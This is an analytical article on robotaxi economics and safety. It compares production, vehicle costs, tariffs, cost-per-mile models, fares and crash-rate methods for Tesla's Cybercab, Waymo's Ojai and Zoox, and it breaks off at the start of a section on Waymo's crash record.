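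Output so far is far below the target speed, at which the line would make 1,000 cars in under three hours. Musk told investors in April to expect a slow start and a steep rise towards the end of the year. The start was slow, and two later counts show no clear sign of a steep rise. NHTSA's investigation covered an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs in early September, and Tesla said in December that more than 1,000 were in Texas. The counts are not directly comparable, because Tesla has also had Cybercabs in other states, and neither gives a monthly rate.

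Deployment seems to limit Cybercab production more than assembly speed does. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla Cybercabs Are Facing An Unexpected Limitation That's Slowing Down Production*, writes that Tesla can build Cybercabs faster than its other cars but that a broader problem keeps it from full production. 新浪科技's *曝特斯拉得州工厂增设夜班提升产能* (2026) gives a likely explanation. When the car-teardown channel Munro Live toured the line, Tesla said it was building Cybercabs faster than its taxi service could deploy them. The line was not running every day, and drone footage from early November showed rows of gold Cybercabs waiting outside the factory.

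If Tesla is holding back production, the low output does not mean that unboxed assembly has failed. Whether the method works at high speed is still unproven, since a line that runs only on some days avoids most of the problems of continuous production.

Tesla is still preparing to build more Cybercabs. Joe Tegtmeyer, who regularly films the factory by drone, says the company is adding a night shift that will double the plant's capacity. 新浪科技 notes that Tesla has not confirmed this and that the extra hours could go to the Model Y. Tesla also plans to end Cybertruck production in Texas by mid-2027 to make room for more Cybercabs (Revell, 2026, *Tesla to wind down Cybertruck production at Texas factory next year*). Quartz, citing Electrek, reported in April that two people who helped prepare the Cybercab for production, its program manager and an assembly leader, had left since February.

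### Zoox's plant in Hayward

Zoox designs and manufactures its own vehicles in California, according to Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*. When the company opened its Hayward plant in June 2025, it said the plant covered 220,000 square feet and would eventually be able to build 10,000 vehicles a year. The plant was then finishing about one vehicle a day, and Zoox hoped to reach three an hour.

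Zoox has not said how many vehicles it has built since. The Next Web put Zoox's fleet at roughly 50 vehicles when the Ojai opened to its first riders in mid-2026, about the same as in September 2025. Building one vehicle per working day would have added well over 100 in that time. Either the plant ran more slowly than that, or Zoox kept many of its new vehicles out of service.

Zoox had little reason to hurry, because it could not charge fares and was initially permitted only 50 vehicles at a time. Its new exemption allows 2,500 a year, a quarter of the plant's stated capacity. Zoox would have to pay for capacity it can't use until that limit rises or the safety standards change.

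### The price of an Ojai

Waymo has not published what an Ojai costs. The Next Web reports a price of about $38,000 for the base vehicle and an expected cost of less than $20,000 for the Driver hardware. It also cites Morgan Stanley's estimate of roughly $125,000 for the whole vehicle. The base vehicle and hardware add up to less than $58,000, which leaves at least $67,000 of that estimate unexplained.

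The low figure for the Driver is plausible. Waymo says lidar has become much cheaper over the past five years as carmakers have started putting it in consumer vehicles, and that radar chips have also become cheaper. Its new cameras cost about the same as ordinary automotive cameras, and the Ojai needs fewer than half as many as the Jaguar. But The Next Web describes the $20,000 as an expectation, and Waymo may be paying more while it builds only a few thousand systems.

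US tariffs could explain part of the gap. In September 2024 the government raised its special duty on Chinese electric cars from 25% to 100%. Importers also pay an ordinary duty of 2.5%, and in April 2025 the government added another 25% on national security grounds. Together these duties come to 127.5%.

Importers pay these duties on the customs value, which is normally the price they pay the foreign seller, excluding ocean shipping. They must also add the value of certain help they gave the seller, such as free tooling or design work done abroad. Importing a van without self-driving equipment lowers its customs value but probably does not avoid the car tariff. Customs rules treat an unfinished product as the finished one if it already has its "essential character", and a van with a body, battery and motors almost certainly does.

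The Next Web says the 100% tariff applies to only $10,000 to $20,000 per van because Waymo imports stripped-down bodies. This is hard to reconcile with a base vehicle that costs $38,000, but that price may already include the duty. If Waymo paid Zeekr $19,000 per van plus a 100% duty, the total would be $38,000 and both figures would be right.

But $19,000 would be very cheap for a large electric van. Zeekr launched a closely related family van, the Mix, in China in 2024 at 279,900 yuan, or about $39,000. That price includes sales tax and equipment that the Ojai's base vehicle lacks, but these probably don't account for half of the price. It seems more likely that $38,000 is the price before duty and that the reported tariff base is too low.

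The table shows how much of Morgan Stanley's estimate remains unexplained in each case, counting only the 100% duty and assuming the Driver costs $20,000.

| Assumption | Base vehicle | Duty | Driver | Total | Missing from $125,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $38,000 is before duty, which applies to all of it | $38,000 | $38,000 | $20,000 | $96,000 | $29,000 |
| $38,000 is before duty, which applies to $20,000 | $38,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $78,000 | $47,000 |
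| $38,000 already includes duty | $38,000 | Included | $20,000 | $58,000 | $67,000 |

In the first case, the other two duties would add $10,450 and reduce the gap to about $18,500. So the tariff could account for most of the difference or none of it.

The Jaguar's price suggests that something besides the tariff is involved. Magna assembled the Jaguar in Austria, so the duty on Chinese cars never applied to it. The Next Web gives about $75,000 for the base car and $200,000 for the complete robotaxi. It also says the new Driver costs less than half as much as the old one, which puts the old one at around $40,000. The base car and the old Driver together come to about $115,000, which leaves $85,000 unexplained.

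Installation is one cost that both vehicles share. If fitting and testing the equipment took 200 hours at $75 an hour, it would add $15,000. Low production volume could matter more. If F is the fixed cost of design, tooling and testing, n the number of vehicles built and c the cost of making each one, then the average cost is

c + F / n

A fixed cost of $200 million, for example, would add $40,000 to each of 5,000 vans but only $4,000 to each of 50,000. An estimate that includes fixed costs would fall quickly as Waymo built more vans, even if no part became cheaper.

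The public figures cannot show how much each of these explanations contributes. Reports of the Morgan Stanley estimate do not break it down, and nobody has said publicly whether the $38,000 includes duty. The uncertainty is large, since the difference between $58,000 and $125,000 per van adds up to $335 million for 5,000 vans.

Morgan Stanley's estimated $75,000 saving over the Jaguar is probably more reliable than either total. If the bank counted installation or development costs that others leave out, it presumably did so for both vehicles, and much of the effect would cancel out.

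### The prices of the Cybercab and the Zoox robotaxi

Tesla has published a selling price for the Cybercab but not its production cost. In February 2026 Musk confirmed a target price of $30,000 or less by 2027, according to *Elon Musk Confirms $30K Tesla Cybercab by 2027* (Jungco, 2026). *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990* (Levin) reports that on 13 November Tesla invited selected customers to order one for $29,990, which makes it the company's cheapest vehicle ever.

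Buyers must also pay $299 a month for the self-driving software, which the car needs to operate. In *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, Potter calculates that the car and subscription would cost about $65,600 over ten years if neither price changes. The subscription accounts for more than half of that. Tesla could therefore sell the car at a loss and still make money, much as printer companies lose money on printers and profit from ink.

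The early sales are also too few to show whether Tesla can sustain the price, because a company can easily absorb a loss on a few cars. Potter reports that deliveries were due to begin in Austin in December, with a non-refundable deposit of $1,000. Musk said at the shareholder meeting that Tesla would sell "a few" that month and expand sales in 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

Still, the Cybercab could plausibly cost about $30,000 to build at high volume, because it has two seats, no lidar and a small battery. At $100 per kilowatt-hour, roughly the world average for electric car batteries, its 48 kWh pack would cost $4,800 and Zoox's 133 kWh pack would cost $13,300.

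The Cybercab's price includes its cameras and computer, so it is more comparable to the cost of a complete Ojai than to that of Zeekr's base vehicle. The Ojai costs roughly twice as much as the Cybercab if the $58,000 figure is right, and four times as much if the $125,000 figure is right. At the lower figure, the two cost almost the same per seat, about $14,500 for the Ojai and $15,000 for the Cybercab. But most taxi trips carry one or two people, so the cost of the whole vehicle matters more than the cost per seat.

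There seems to be no credible public estimate of the Zoox robotaxi's cost, and it has no list price because Zoox doesn't sell its vehicles. The cost is probably high for now, because the company has to spread the cost of designing an unusual vehicle and running its own plant over very few units. If that fixed cost were $200 million, the formula above would add $400,000 per vehicle for a total of 500 vehicles, or $20,000 per vehicle for 10,000. Zoox's actual fixed cost is unknown, but if it is higher than Waymo's, Zoox will benefit more from each additional vehicle.

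### The ban on Chinese connected-vehicle technology

The tariff makes a Chinese-built van more expensive, but a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 could keep it out of the country. Officials were concerned that connected cars could send sensitive data to a foreign government, or that someone abroad could take control of them.

The rule covers a car's automated driving system and the equipment that connects the car to the outside world, such as its cellular, satellite and Wi-Fi links. From model year 2027, companies may not import or sell passenger vehicles with software for either system if the software's supplier has certain links to China or Russia. From model year 2030, the ban extends to connectivity hardware.

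Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control face a broader ban. From model year 2027, they may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there. Model year 2027 cars first went on sale during 2026, so these restrictions have begun to take effect.

The rule does not ban Chinese bodies, motors or batteries, so Waymo can still use Zeekr's vans. According to InsideEVs, Waymo says its base vehicles have no Chinese-origin communications or connected systems. Waymo adds its own in Arizona, so an American company, rather than Zeekr, turns the van into a connected vehicle.

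Fix (2026), in *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?*, objects to this distinction and asks who is checking Waymo's assurances. Polestar, a Swedish electric car brand controlled by Geely's founder, sells connected cars under its own name, whereas Zeekr supplies Waymo with an unconnected one. That partly explains the different treatment. The rule requires companies to file declarations that they comply, and the Commerce Department can investigate them. Like self-certification under the vehicle safety standards, this system relies heavily on what companies declare.

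Fix has a reasonable point about security, even if Waymo complies. The base vehicle still needs electronics to run its motors and battery, and malicious code in them could do harm without its own internet connection. Removing the Chinese communications equipment makes remote control and spying much harder, since an attacker would have to get through Waymo's systems, but it cannot rule out every hidden fault. Many other cars also contain Chinese electronics, so the concern supports inspecting components more closely as well as restricting one brand.

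Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, criticized Waymo's use of Chinese vehicles at a hearing in February 2026. He is the lead sponsor of the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee advanced in July. The bill would write most of the existing restrictions into law and extend them to Iran and North Korea (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). It could also ban connected vehicles from any manufacturer in which Chinese entities own or control more than 15%.

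Zeekr is far above that threshold, so the final law's definition of "manufacturer" matters more to Waymo than the exact percentage. The Ojai might still qualify if the law treated Waymo as its manufacturer, but if it treated Zeekr as the manufacturer, replacing the van's software would not make it eligible.

Moreno's case is partly economic. He told colleagues that "we will not commit industrial suicide" by letting China take over the car industry. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, warned that the bill would need substantial changes to become law. Li reports concerns that it could apply to European carmakers and raise costs for American producers of electric vehicles. Mercedes-Benz might be affected because two Chinese shareholders have each held just under 10% of the company, and their combined stake would exceed the 15% limit.

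This bill, like the House bill on exemptions, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first, though senators can reintroduce it. A ban on importing, building and selling these vehicles would not by itself remove Ojais already in service, so Waymo has a good reason to import vans early.

### The Hyundai Ioniq 5

Waymo could keep growing with the Hyundai Ioniq 5 if it can no longer import the Ojai. Hyundai builds this electric SUV in Georgia and sells it to ordinary drivers. The tariff on imported Chinese cars does not apply to it, and InsideEVs expects it to face fewer regulatory hurdles. Waymo can also rearrange the sixth-generation Driver's sensors to suit the Hyundai without developing a new system.

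The Hyundai may not cost Waymo more, either. Its 2026 version had a starting price of about $35,000 for American consumers, slightly less than the reported $38,000 for the Ojai's base vehicle. If Waymo has to pay a 100% duty on the Ojai, its base vehicle costs more than twice as much as the Hyundai. Waymo would also need to pay to make the Hyundai ready for driverless use, but it would share the cost of the basic car with Hyundai's other customers.

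Passengers would lose some of the Ojai's advantages in the Ioniq 5, which has a lower roof and ordinary hinged doors. The hinged doors could bring back the Jaguar's problem with doors left open unless Waymo adds a way to close them.

Waymo cannot switch immediately to the Hyundai Ioniq 5. It was still testing the car in July, and InsideEVs wrote that public rides might be a while away. A sudden ban on Ojai imports would slow Waymo's growth until the Hyundai was ready. InsideEVs also reports that Toyota's electric bZ will become a Waymo robotaxi from 2027, which would give the company a third vehicle supplier for the same Waymo Driver.

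## Cost per mile of running each vehicle

A taxi company recovers the price of a car over several years and a great many miles. What a trip costs the company therefore depends on how busy the car is, and on the depots and staff behind it, as well as on the price. A short formula combines these costs:

C = ((P − R) / L + v + F / M) / (1 − d)

C is the cost per paid mile, meaning a mile with a passenger on board. P is the purchase price, R the resale value and L the vehicle's lifetime mileage. The running cost per mile, v, covers energy, tires and repairs. F is the fixed cost per day of depot space, cleaning, remote staff and insurance, and M is the miles driven per day. Dividing by 1 − d, where d is the share of miles driven empty, spreads the cost of empty miles over the paid ones. If 40% of miles are empty, the vehicle drives 1.67 miles for each paid mile.

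The formula leaves out research, software development and head-office costs. It also leaves out interest on the money that bought the vehicle.

### Lifetime and daily use

Robotaxi companies do not publish how long they expect their vehicles to last, so any lifetime figure is an assumption. For a well-maintained electric taxi, 300,000 miles seems reasonable. The Cybercab's battery would go through about 1,030 full charges over that distance, which lithium-ion batteries can generally withstand with some loss of range. The doors and seats would have to last about 45,000 trips, based on Waymo's average trip length.

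A robotaxi can also become obsolete before it wears out, for example because newer sensors replace the ones it carries. This is a good reason to repeat any calculation with half the assumed lifetime.

Used robotaxis have few obvious buyers, so their resale value, R, may be close to zero. Tesla could recover more by selling old Cybercabs to private owners, although Hogan reports in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* that Musk expects Tesla to own most of the cars. A resale value of $10,000 would reduce the cost of a paid mile by less than 6 cents.

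Waymo's cars each drove an estimated average of nearly 130 miles a day in February 2026. The company was providing more than 400,000 rides a week that month, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), and had roughly 3,000 cars that winter. The estimate assumes 6.7 miles per trip, Waymo's California average with empty miles included.

Cumulative mileage gives a somewhat higher estimate of daily miles per car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless total at 170.7 million miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. Waymo's safety analysis puts the total at 270 million by late June 2026. The difference works out to about 550,000 miles a day, or 137 to 183 per car for a fleet of 3,000 to 4,000. This is probably a little too high, because the later total covers a fifth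 metropolitan area. A value of 150 miles a day fits both estimates fairly well. At that rate, a car would take five and a half years to reach 300,000 miles.

### Running costs and fixed costs

Energy is a small part of v. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the Cybercab uses about 3.3 cents of electricity per mile. Even if the Ojai uses twice as much, the difference is only 5.5 cents per paid mile. A set of tires that costs $800 and lasts 40,000 miles adds 2 cents per mile. With about 10 cents for repairs, v is roughly 15 cents.

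Fixed costs are harder to estimate because no company publishes them. The following values are assumptions that add up to $90 per vehicle per day:

- Cleaning and inspection cost $30.
- Depot space and charging equipment cost $20.
- Remote staff cost $20. One worker on duty for every 40 cars, at $30 an hour around the clock, comes to $18.
- Insurance costs $20.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* provides some evidence for the insurance figure. It counts 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026 and estimates that the cars drove about 116 million miles, which gives 5.6 crashes per million miles, with a plausible range of 4.8 to 6.3. At that rate, a car driving 150 miles a day would be in a crash about once every three and a quarter years. If the average crash cost the company $20,000, that would be $17 a day. Many of these crashes are minor or another driver's fault, so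 the real average could be much lower, but a single serious injury can cost millions.

A car with a human driver provides a benchmark. *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), a study of how to combine buses with taxis, estimates the driver's wage at $1.39 per mile and the cost of owning and running the car at $0.82, for a total of $2.21 per mile driven. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) uses $26.35 per vehicle hour for an Uber-type service, including labor. This equals $2.20 per mile at 12 mph, the average speed used in the wage estimate.

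Removing the driver saves about $208 on a 150-mile day. A robotaxi company can spend $90 a day on fixed costs and still keep about $118 of that saving.

### Empty miles

The best evidence on empty miles (d) comes from California, where Waymo has to report its miles in three phases: waiting for a request, driving to a pickup, and carrying a passenger. Abdelhalim found that empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 in August 2023 to 2.8 at the end of 2025. But the share of miles driven empty stopped falling by mid-2025 and stayed at 43% to 45%.

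The share of miles that Waymo cars drive without passengers has since fallen slightly, to 41% in April to June 2026, based on monthly totals that Platform Aeronaut compiled. For each trip, a car averaged 3.9 miles with passengers, 1.0 mile to the pickup and 1.75 miles without an assigned passenger. The 2026 totals are incomplete, but the share had also declined gradually from January to March.

Waymo's share of empty miles is about the same as that of human ride-hailing drivers. Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate that more than 40% of conventional ride-hailing miles are empty. Human drivers can wait in a parking space, and a robotaxi company could save a lot by having its cars do the same. If Waymo's cars parked until they had a request, their empty share would fall to about 20%.

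Parking would reduce energy use, tire wear and depreciation, but not the fixed cost per paid mile. That cost is F divided by paid miles per day, so it falls only if the car completes more trips. Charging also limits these savings, because the car usually drives to the charger empty. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), which models robotaxi fleets, treats charging as a third option for an idle car, besides waiting and moving elsewhere.

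Zoox has more to gain than Waymo from reducing empty miles. The share of its California miles driven without passengers fell from 75% in January 2026 to 57% in June, according to Platform Aeronaut. Zoox drove 4.0 miles for each mile with passengers in January and 2.3 in June, compared with 1.7 for Waymo. If the two companies spent the same on every mile driven, Zoox's cost per mile with passengers would be 36% higher than Waymo's at the June rate. Zoox's small fleet and free service explain some of this difference, and the rapid improvement suggests that the vehicle's design is not the cause.

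Tesla has no comparable figures, because its driverless service operates only in Texas and Florida, outside California's reporting rules.

### A worked example

Suppose that each vehicle has no resale value (R = 0), lasts 300,000 miles (L) and drives 40% of them empty (d = 0.4). The lifetime and the empty share are assumptions, although the empty share is close to what Waymo reports. An Ojai at Morgan Stanley's estimate of $125,000 costs $95,000 more than a $30,000 Cybercab. That difference is 32 cents per mile driven, or 53 cents per paid mile, because only 60% of miles are paid. The Ojai's $20,000 sensor and computer set accounts for 11 of those 53 cents.

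If the vehicles last only 150,000 miles, these figures double to $1.06 and 22 cents.

On an average Waymo trip of 3.9 paid miles, the full price difference comes to about $2.07 at the longer lifetime. The sensors and computers account for 43 cents of that, and the rest comes from other parts of the car or from whatever else the Morgan Stanley estimate includes. Leaving out lidar and radar therefore saves Tesla much less per trip than the long argument about their cost might suggest.

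The next table adds the assumed running cost of 15 cents a mile and fixed cost of $90 a day, spread over 150 miles. It includes both the lower estimate of the Ojai's price, $58,000, and the higher one.

| Vehicle | Purchase cost per paid mile | Total, 300,000-mile life | Total, 150,000-mile life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercab, $30,000 | $0.17 | $1.42 | $1.58 |
| Ojai, $58,000 | $0.32 | $1.57 | $1.89 |
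| Ojai, $125,000 | $0.69 | $1.94 | $2.64 |

Uncertainty about the Ojai's price matters more than the price of its sensors. The two estimates for the van differ by 37 cents per paid mile, while the lower estimate is 16 cents above the Cybercab's. Zoox's vehicle is not in the table because its cost is unknown.

All of these totals are well below the cost of a human-driven car, which is $2.21 per mile driven, or $3.68 per paid mile with the same share of empty miles.

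Interest would widen the gap a little. Over its life, a vehicle ties up roughly half its purchase price on average. Interest of 10% a year on that amount would add about 19 cents per paid mile to the $125,000 Ojai and less than 5 cents to the Cybercab. Waymo now has interest to pay, since it took out its first loan, of $5 billion, in October 2026.

### Cost per passenger

Each vehicle costs the same per mile however many people it carries. The Ojai costs $1.94 per mile and the Cybercab $1.42, so with two people on board, the cost per person is 97 cents in the Ojai and 71 cents in the Cybercab.

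Groups of three or four need two Cybercabs, which together cost $2.83 per mile. For three people, that is 94 cents per mile each, compared with 65 cents in an Ojai. The purchase price of an Ojai could be as high as $285,000 and it would still carry such a group for less than two Cybercabs.

A fleet has to serve both small and larger groups. With the party sizes in Waymo's 2025 data, two-seaters need 109 car trips to carry the 137 passengers that four-seaters carry in 100. If groups of every size travel the same distance, the average cost per passenger-mile is $1.13 for a Cybercab fleet, $1.15 for Ojais at $58,000 each and $1.42 for Ojais at $125,000 each. The Ojai becomes cheaper per passenger-mile than the Cybercab when its price falls below about $53,000.

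That threshold depends on group size. It rises to about $67,000 in the nightlife and airport example, which has more large groups, so an Ojai at the lower price would be the cheaper vehicle. Zoox's average party is 1.2 people, so its four seats currently save little.

### When cheap hardware matters

The following table starts with the $125,000 Ojai, at $1.94 per paid mile, and changes one number at a time.

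| Change | New cost per paid mile | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Price falls from $125,000 to $30,000 | $1.42 | $0.53 |
| Fixed cost falls from $90 to $45 a day | $1.44 | $0.50 |
| Daily distance rises from 150 to 250 miles | $1.54 | $0.40 |
| Empty share falls from 40% to 30% | $1.67 | $0.28 |
| Sensor and computer set becomes free | $1.83 | $0.11 |

Halving the cost of cleaning, depots, remote staff and insurance would save Waymo almost as much as buying its vans at the Cybercab's price. A Cybercab that drives only 75 miles a day costs $2.42 per paid mile, much more than an Ojai that drives 150, even though the Ojai is more expensive to buy. The Cybercab would have to drive about 98 miles a day to match that Ojai's cost per paid mile.

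Tesla therefore needs enough customers as well as cheap cars. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin during one week in October, but that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally each week. Waymo's larger total spreads the cost of software and remote operations over more trips, although it doesn't show that each Waymo car is busier, since Waymo also has more cars.

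Cheap hardware matters more once other costs have fallen. Suppose Tesla and Waymo both reduce fixed costs to $20 a day and drive each car 200 miles. A Cybercab then costs 58 cents per paid mile and a $125,000 Ojai costs $1.11. The difference is still 53 cents, but Waymo's cost is now nearly double Tesla's, and Tesla could set fares that Waymo could not match. Tesla's strategy makes the most sense in such a mature market. Waymo would have time to respond, because the price of an Ojai should also fall as production grows.

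### What passengers pay

The largest recent fare comparison comes from Obi (2026), an app that compares ride-hailing prices. The study covers the San Francisco Bay Area from 27 November 2025 to 1 January 2026 and, according to TechYes, includes 94,348 rides. Molla explains in Sherwood News that these were simulated requests, so the study measured quoted fares rather than what passengers paid.

Tesla's average fare was $8.17, compared with $15.47 for Lyft, about $17.50 for Uber and just under $20 for Waymo. Median fares, which a few long trips cannot distort, were $7.39 for Tesla and $12.99 for Lyft, according to TaxiPoint. But Tesla customers waited nearly 16 minutes on average, compared with three to six minutes for the other services.

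Tesla's fares are weak evidence of what a Cybercab costs to run. The study predates the car's launch, and every Tesla in it had a human safety driver. Obi puts Tesla's price at $1.99 per kilometer, or $3.20 per mile, which is below the $3.68 benchmark cost above for a car with a driver, so Tesla was probably losing money on these rides to attract customers. Cheaper hardware also can't explain why Tesla's average fare was more than $11 below Waymo's, because the whole difference in vehicle price amounts to about $2 on a typical trip.

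ThePricer, a consumer price guide, gives illustrative Austin fares for Tesla's driverless service of $5.80 for 2 miles, $10 for 5 miles and $17 for 10 miles. These fit a charge of $3 plus $1.40 per mile. At that rate, a 3.9-mile trip would cost about $8.50, or $2.16 per mile. That would cover the modeled cost of a Cybercab driving 150 miles a day, but not of one driving 75. ThePricer is a weaker source than Obi's survey, and Tesla's app shows the actual fare before each ride.

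Zoox wants to match the price of "comfort" ride-hailing, which costs 20% to 40% more than the standard tier, according to a Reuters estimate cited in Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026). The premium varies a lot; on one Detroit trip that the article priced, it was 56% at Uber and 10% at Lyft. Adding 20% to 40% to Lyft's average San Francisco fare would give $18.56 to $21.66, about the same as Waymo's fare, though prices in Las Vegas may differ. Zoox does not charge extra if its vehicle takes a longer route than planned, so the company bears the cost of detours.

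Waymo also began offering a $30-a-month membership in June 2026. Miller (2026) considered it poor value in *Waymo's monthly membership seems like a bad deal*. The fee gives Waymo revenue that does not depend on how far a customer travels.

So far, none of the three companies seems to set its fares by adding a margin to its costs. Waymo charges roughly what customers will pay for a car without a driver, while Tesla has used low prices to win riders. According to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026), busy vehicles and low labor costs should make robotaxis the cheapest option over time, but passengers will benefit only if competition forces companies to pass on the savings.

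### Tesla's cost targets

When Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024, Musk said its operating cost would fall to about 20 cents a mile over time. He expected passengers to pay 30 to 40 cents a mile, including taxes. In 2025 Tesla said the car was engineered for the lowest operating cost per mile, according to the brokerage site Longport, whose account gives no figure.

The 20-cent target is far below the 85 cents per mile driven that the worked example gives for the Cybercab. If the target includes the car itself, the purchase price accounts for 10 cents and electricity for another 3.3, which leaves only about $10 a day for tires, repairs, cleaning, depots, remote staff and insurance. A Cybercab that lasted a million miles and drove 300 miles every day would leave about $41 a day. That might just be enough with automated cleaning and very few remote staff, but the car would have to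 work for nine years and its battery would go through almost 3,500 full charges.

Musk may have meant only the running costs, which would make 20 cents much easier to reach. The planned fare would still leave little margin over those costs. With 40% of miles driven without passengers, 20 cents per mile driven becomes 33 cents per paid mile, which is already within the range passengers were supposed to pay.

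Pueyo predicts in *The Race between Waymo, Cybercab, and Uber* that robotaxis will cost about one-eighth as much per mile as an Uber. He reasons that drivers and Uber's share take 70% of the revenue, and that insurance and other costs will also fall. Removing that 70% would bring a ride down to 30% of the Uber price. To reach one-eighth, the remaining costs would also have to fall by 58%, and a robotaxi company would have to spend almost nothing on its app, depots and remote support.

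### Profits and losses

Alphabet publishes Waymo's results only as part of Other Bets, a division that also sells internet service. Hong reports that the division had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier the loss was $1.43 billion.

Only outside estimates of Waymo's revenue are available. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* puts it at $355 million a year as of February 2026, and The Next Web gives a similar figure. At 400,000 rides a week, that is about $17 per ride, fairly close to the fares in Obi's survey. If trips elsewhere are similar in length to those in California, Waymo earns about $4.30 per paid mile.

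This is more than twice the modeled cost of even the expensive Ojai. The assumed fixed costs could be too low, but an Ojai would still cover its own costs unless they exceeded $300 per vehicle per day. The division's loss therefore probably comes mostly from research, preparation for new cities and other work that Waymo pays for regardless of how many rides it sells, along with losses in Alphabet's other businesses.

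Cheaper vans would do little to reduce that loss at Waymo's present size. Axios reported in August that Waymo provides about 500,000 trips a week, which amounts to roughly 25 million paid miles a quarter. Saving 53 cents on each mile would cut costs by less than $14 million a quarter, under 1% of the division's loss. Waymo needs many more rides to cover its development costs, and the price of each vehicle won't have much effect on its profits until it has them.

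Tesla's robotaxi business is too small to have its own line in the company's accounts. Tesla's second-quarter results (Tesla, 2026) list revenue from cars, energy and services. On the earnings call, Tesla (2026) described the robotaxi investments within its services business as "marginal today". Its robotaxis had driven just over 380,000 miles without a supervisor by then. Even if passengers had paid $2.16 for every one of those miles, fares would have totaled less than $1 million, while Tesla's revenue from cars was $20.5 billion in that quarter alone. These results cover the period before the Cybercab began carrying passengers, so they cannot show whether the car makes money.

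Amazon doesn't report Zoox's results either. Levinson told Axios that Zoox would spend "double-digit billions" to expand its technology, and the company had built only a little more than 100 vehicles by August. If it spends $10 billion and eventually runs 10,000 vehicles for 300,000 miles each, with 40% of miles empty, the spending comes to $5.56 per paid mile. With 100,000 vehicles it would be 56 cents, but Zoox would need ten years at its full planned capacity of 10,000 vehicles a year to build that many. Some of the spending will pay for the vehicles themselves, so adding all of it to the formula would count part of the cost twice.

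## Crashes, recalls and service suspensions

Nearly everything known about how often robotaxis crash comes from Waymo's older Jaguars. No one can calculate a reliable crash rate for the Ojai, the Cybercab or the Zoox vehicle, because they are too new or their companies publish too little data. The Jaguars' record is still relevant to the Ojai, which uses a newer version of the same Waymo Driver. Several individual incidents also show whether the sensors, the software or the vehicle's body failed.

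### How to compare crash rates

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has covered crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021. The order does not require companies to report their mileage. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and other companies do not.

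For human drivers, researchers use police crash records and government estimates of traffic. The comparison is fair only if both sides cover the same cities, the same kinds of road and crashes of the same severity. The reduction is then

1 − (C<sub>r</sub> / M<sub>r</sub>) / (C<sub>h</sub> / M<sub>h</sub>)

where C is the number of vehicles in crashes, M the miles driven, r stands for robotaxis and h for human drivers.

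Comparing robotaxi crash rates with human ones requires counting crashed vehicles for both. Waymo gives a national example from 2022, when police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right benchmark. Using 1.9 would make robotaxis' crash rate relative to human drivers look about 1.7 times as high as it is.

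Minor crashes cause a larger distortion. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. People leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, the study behind IIHS's summary, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 robotaxi and test-vehicle crashes and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police.

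Those judgements depend on the companies' own descriptions. Nearly all of these contained redactions, and the companies had blacked out some entirely. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify a larger set of the same reports. The model classified 18% of the crashes in which an airbag had deployed as ones where nobody would have called the police, because the descriptions never mentioned the airbag.

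Many reports also involve cars with a human monitor, who may prevent crashes that the software would have caused. These reports are hard to separate from those about driverless cars because companies record the operator differently. Waymo enters "none" for a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that keeping only the "none" entries for 2021 to 2024 leaves 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

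Even towing is a misleading sign of severity, because companies often tow a robotaxi just because a knocked sensor stops it from driving itself. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did.

### How many miles are enough

Serious crashes are so rare that a short record without one proves very little. Suppose a fleet drives m million miles and its true rate is λ serious crashes per million miles. If crashes happen independently, the chance of seeing none is

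P(0) = e<sup>−λm</sup>

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no serious crashes. Setting P(0) to 0.05 gives λm = −ln 0.05, or about 3. After one million miles without a serious crash, the true rate could therefore still be as high as three per million miles.

Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so that limit is 14 times the human rate. A robotaxi fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to bring its upper limit down to the human rate.

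Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same 67 million miles, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. But in Atlanta they would have had about two over 8.6 million miles, and a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have a 15% chance of having none.

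Small samples can also overstate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 3.6 crashes per million miles in Austin, slightly more than the 3.48 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, and its 95% range is about 0.4 to 13.

### Waymo's record

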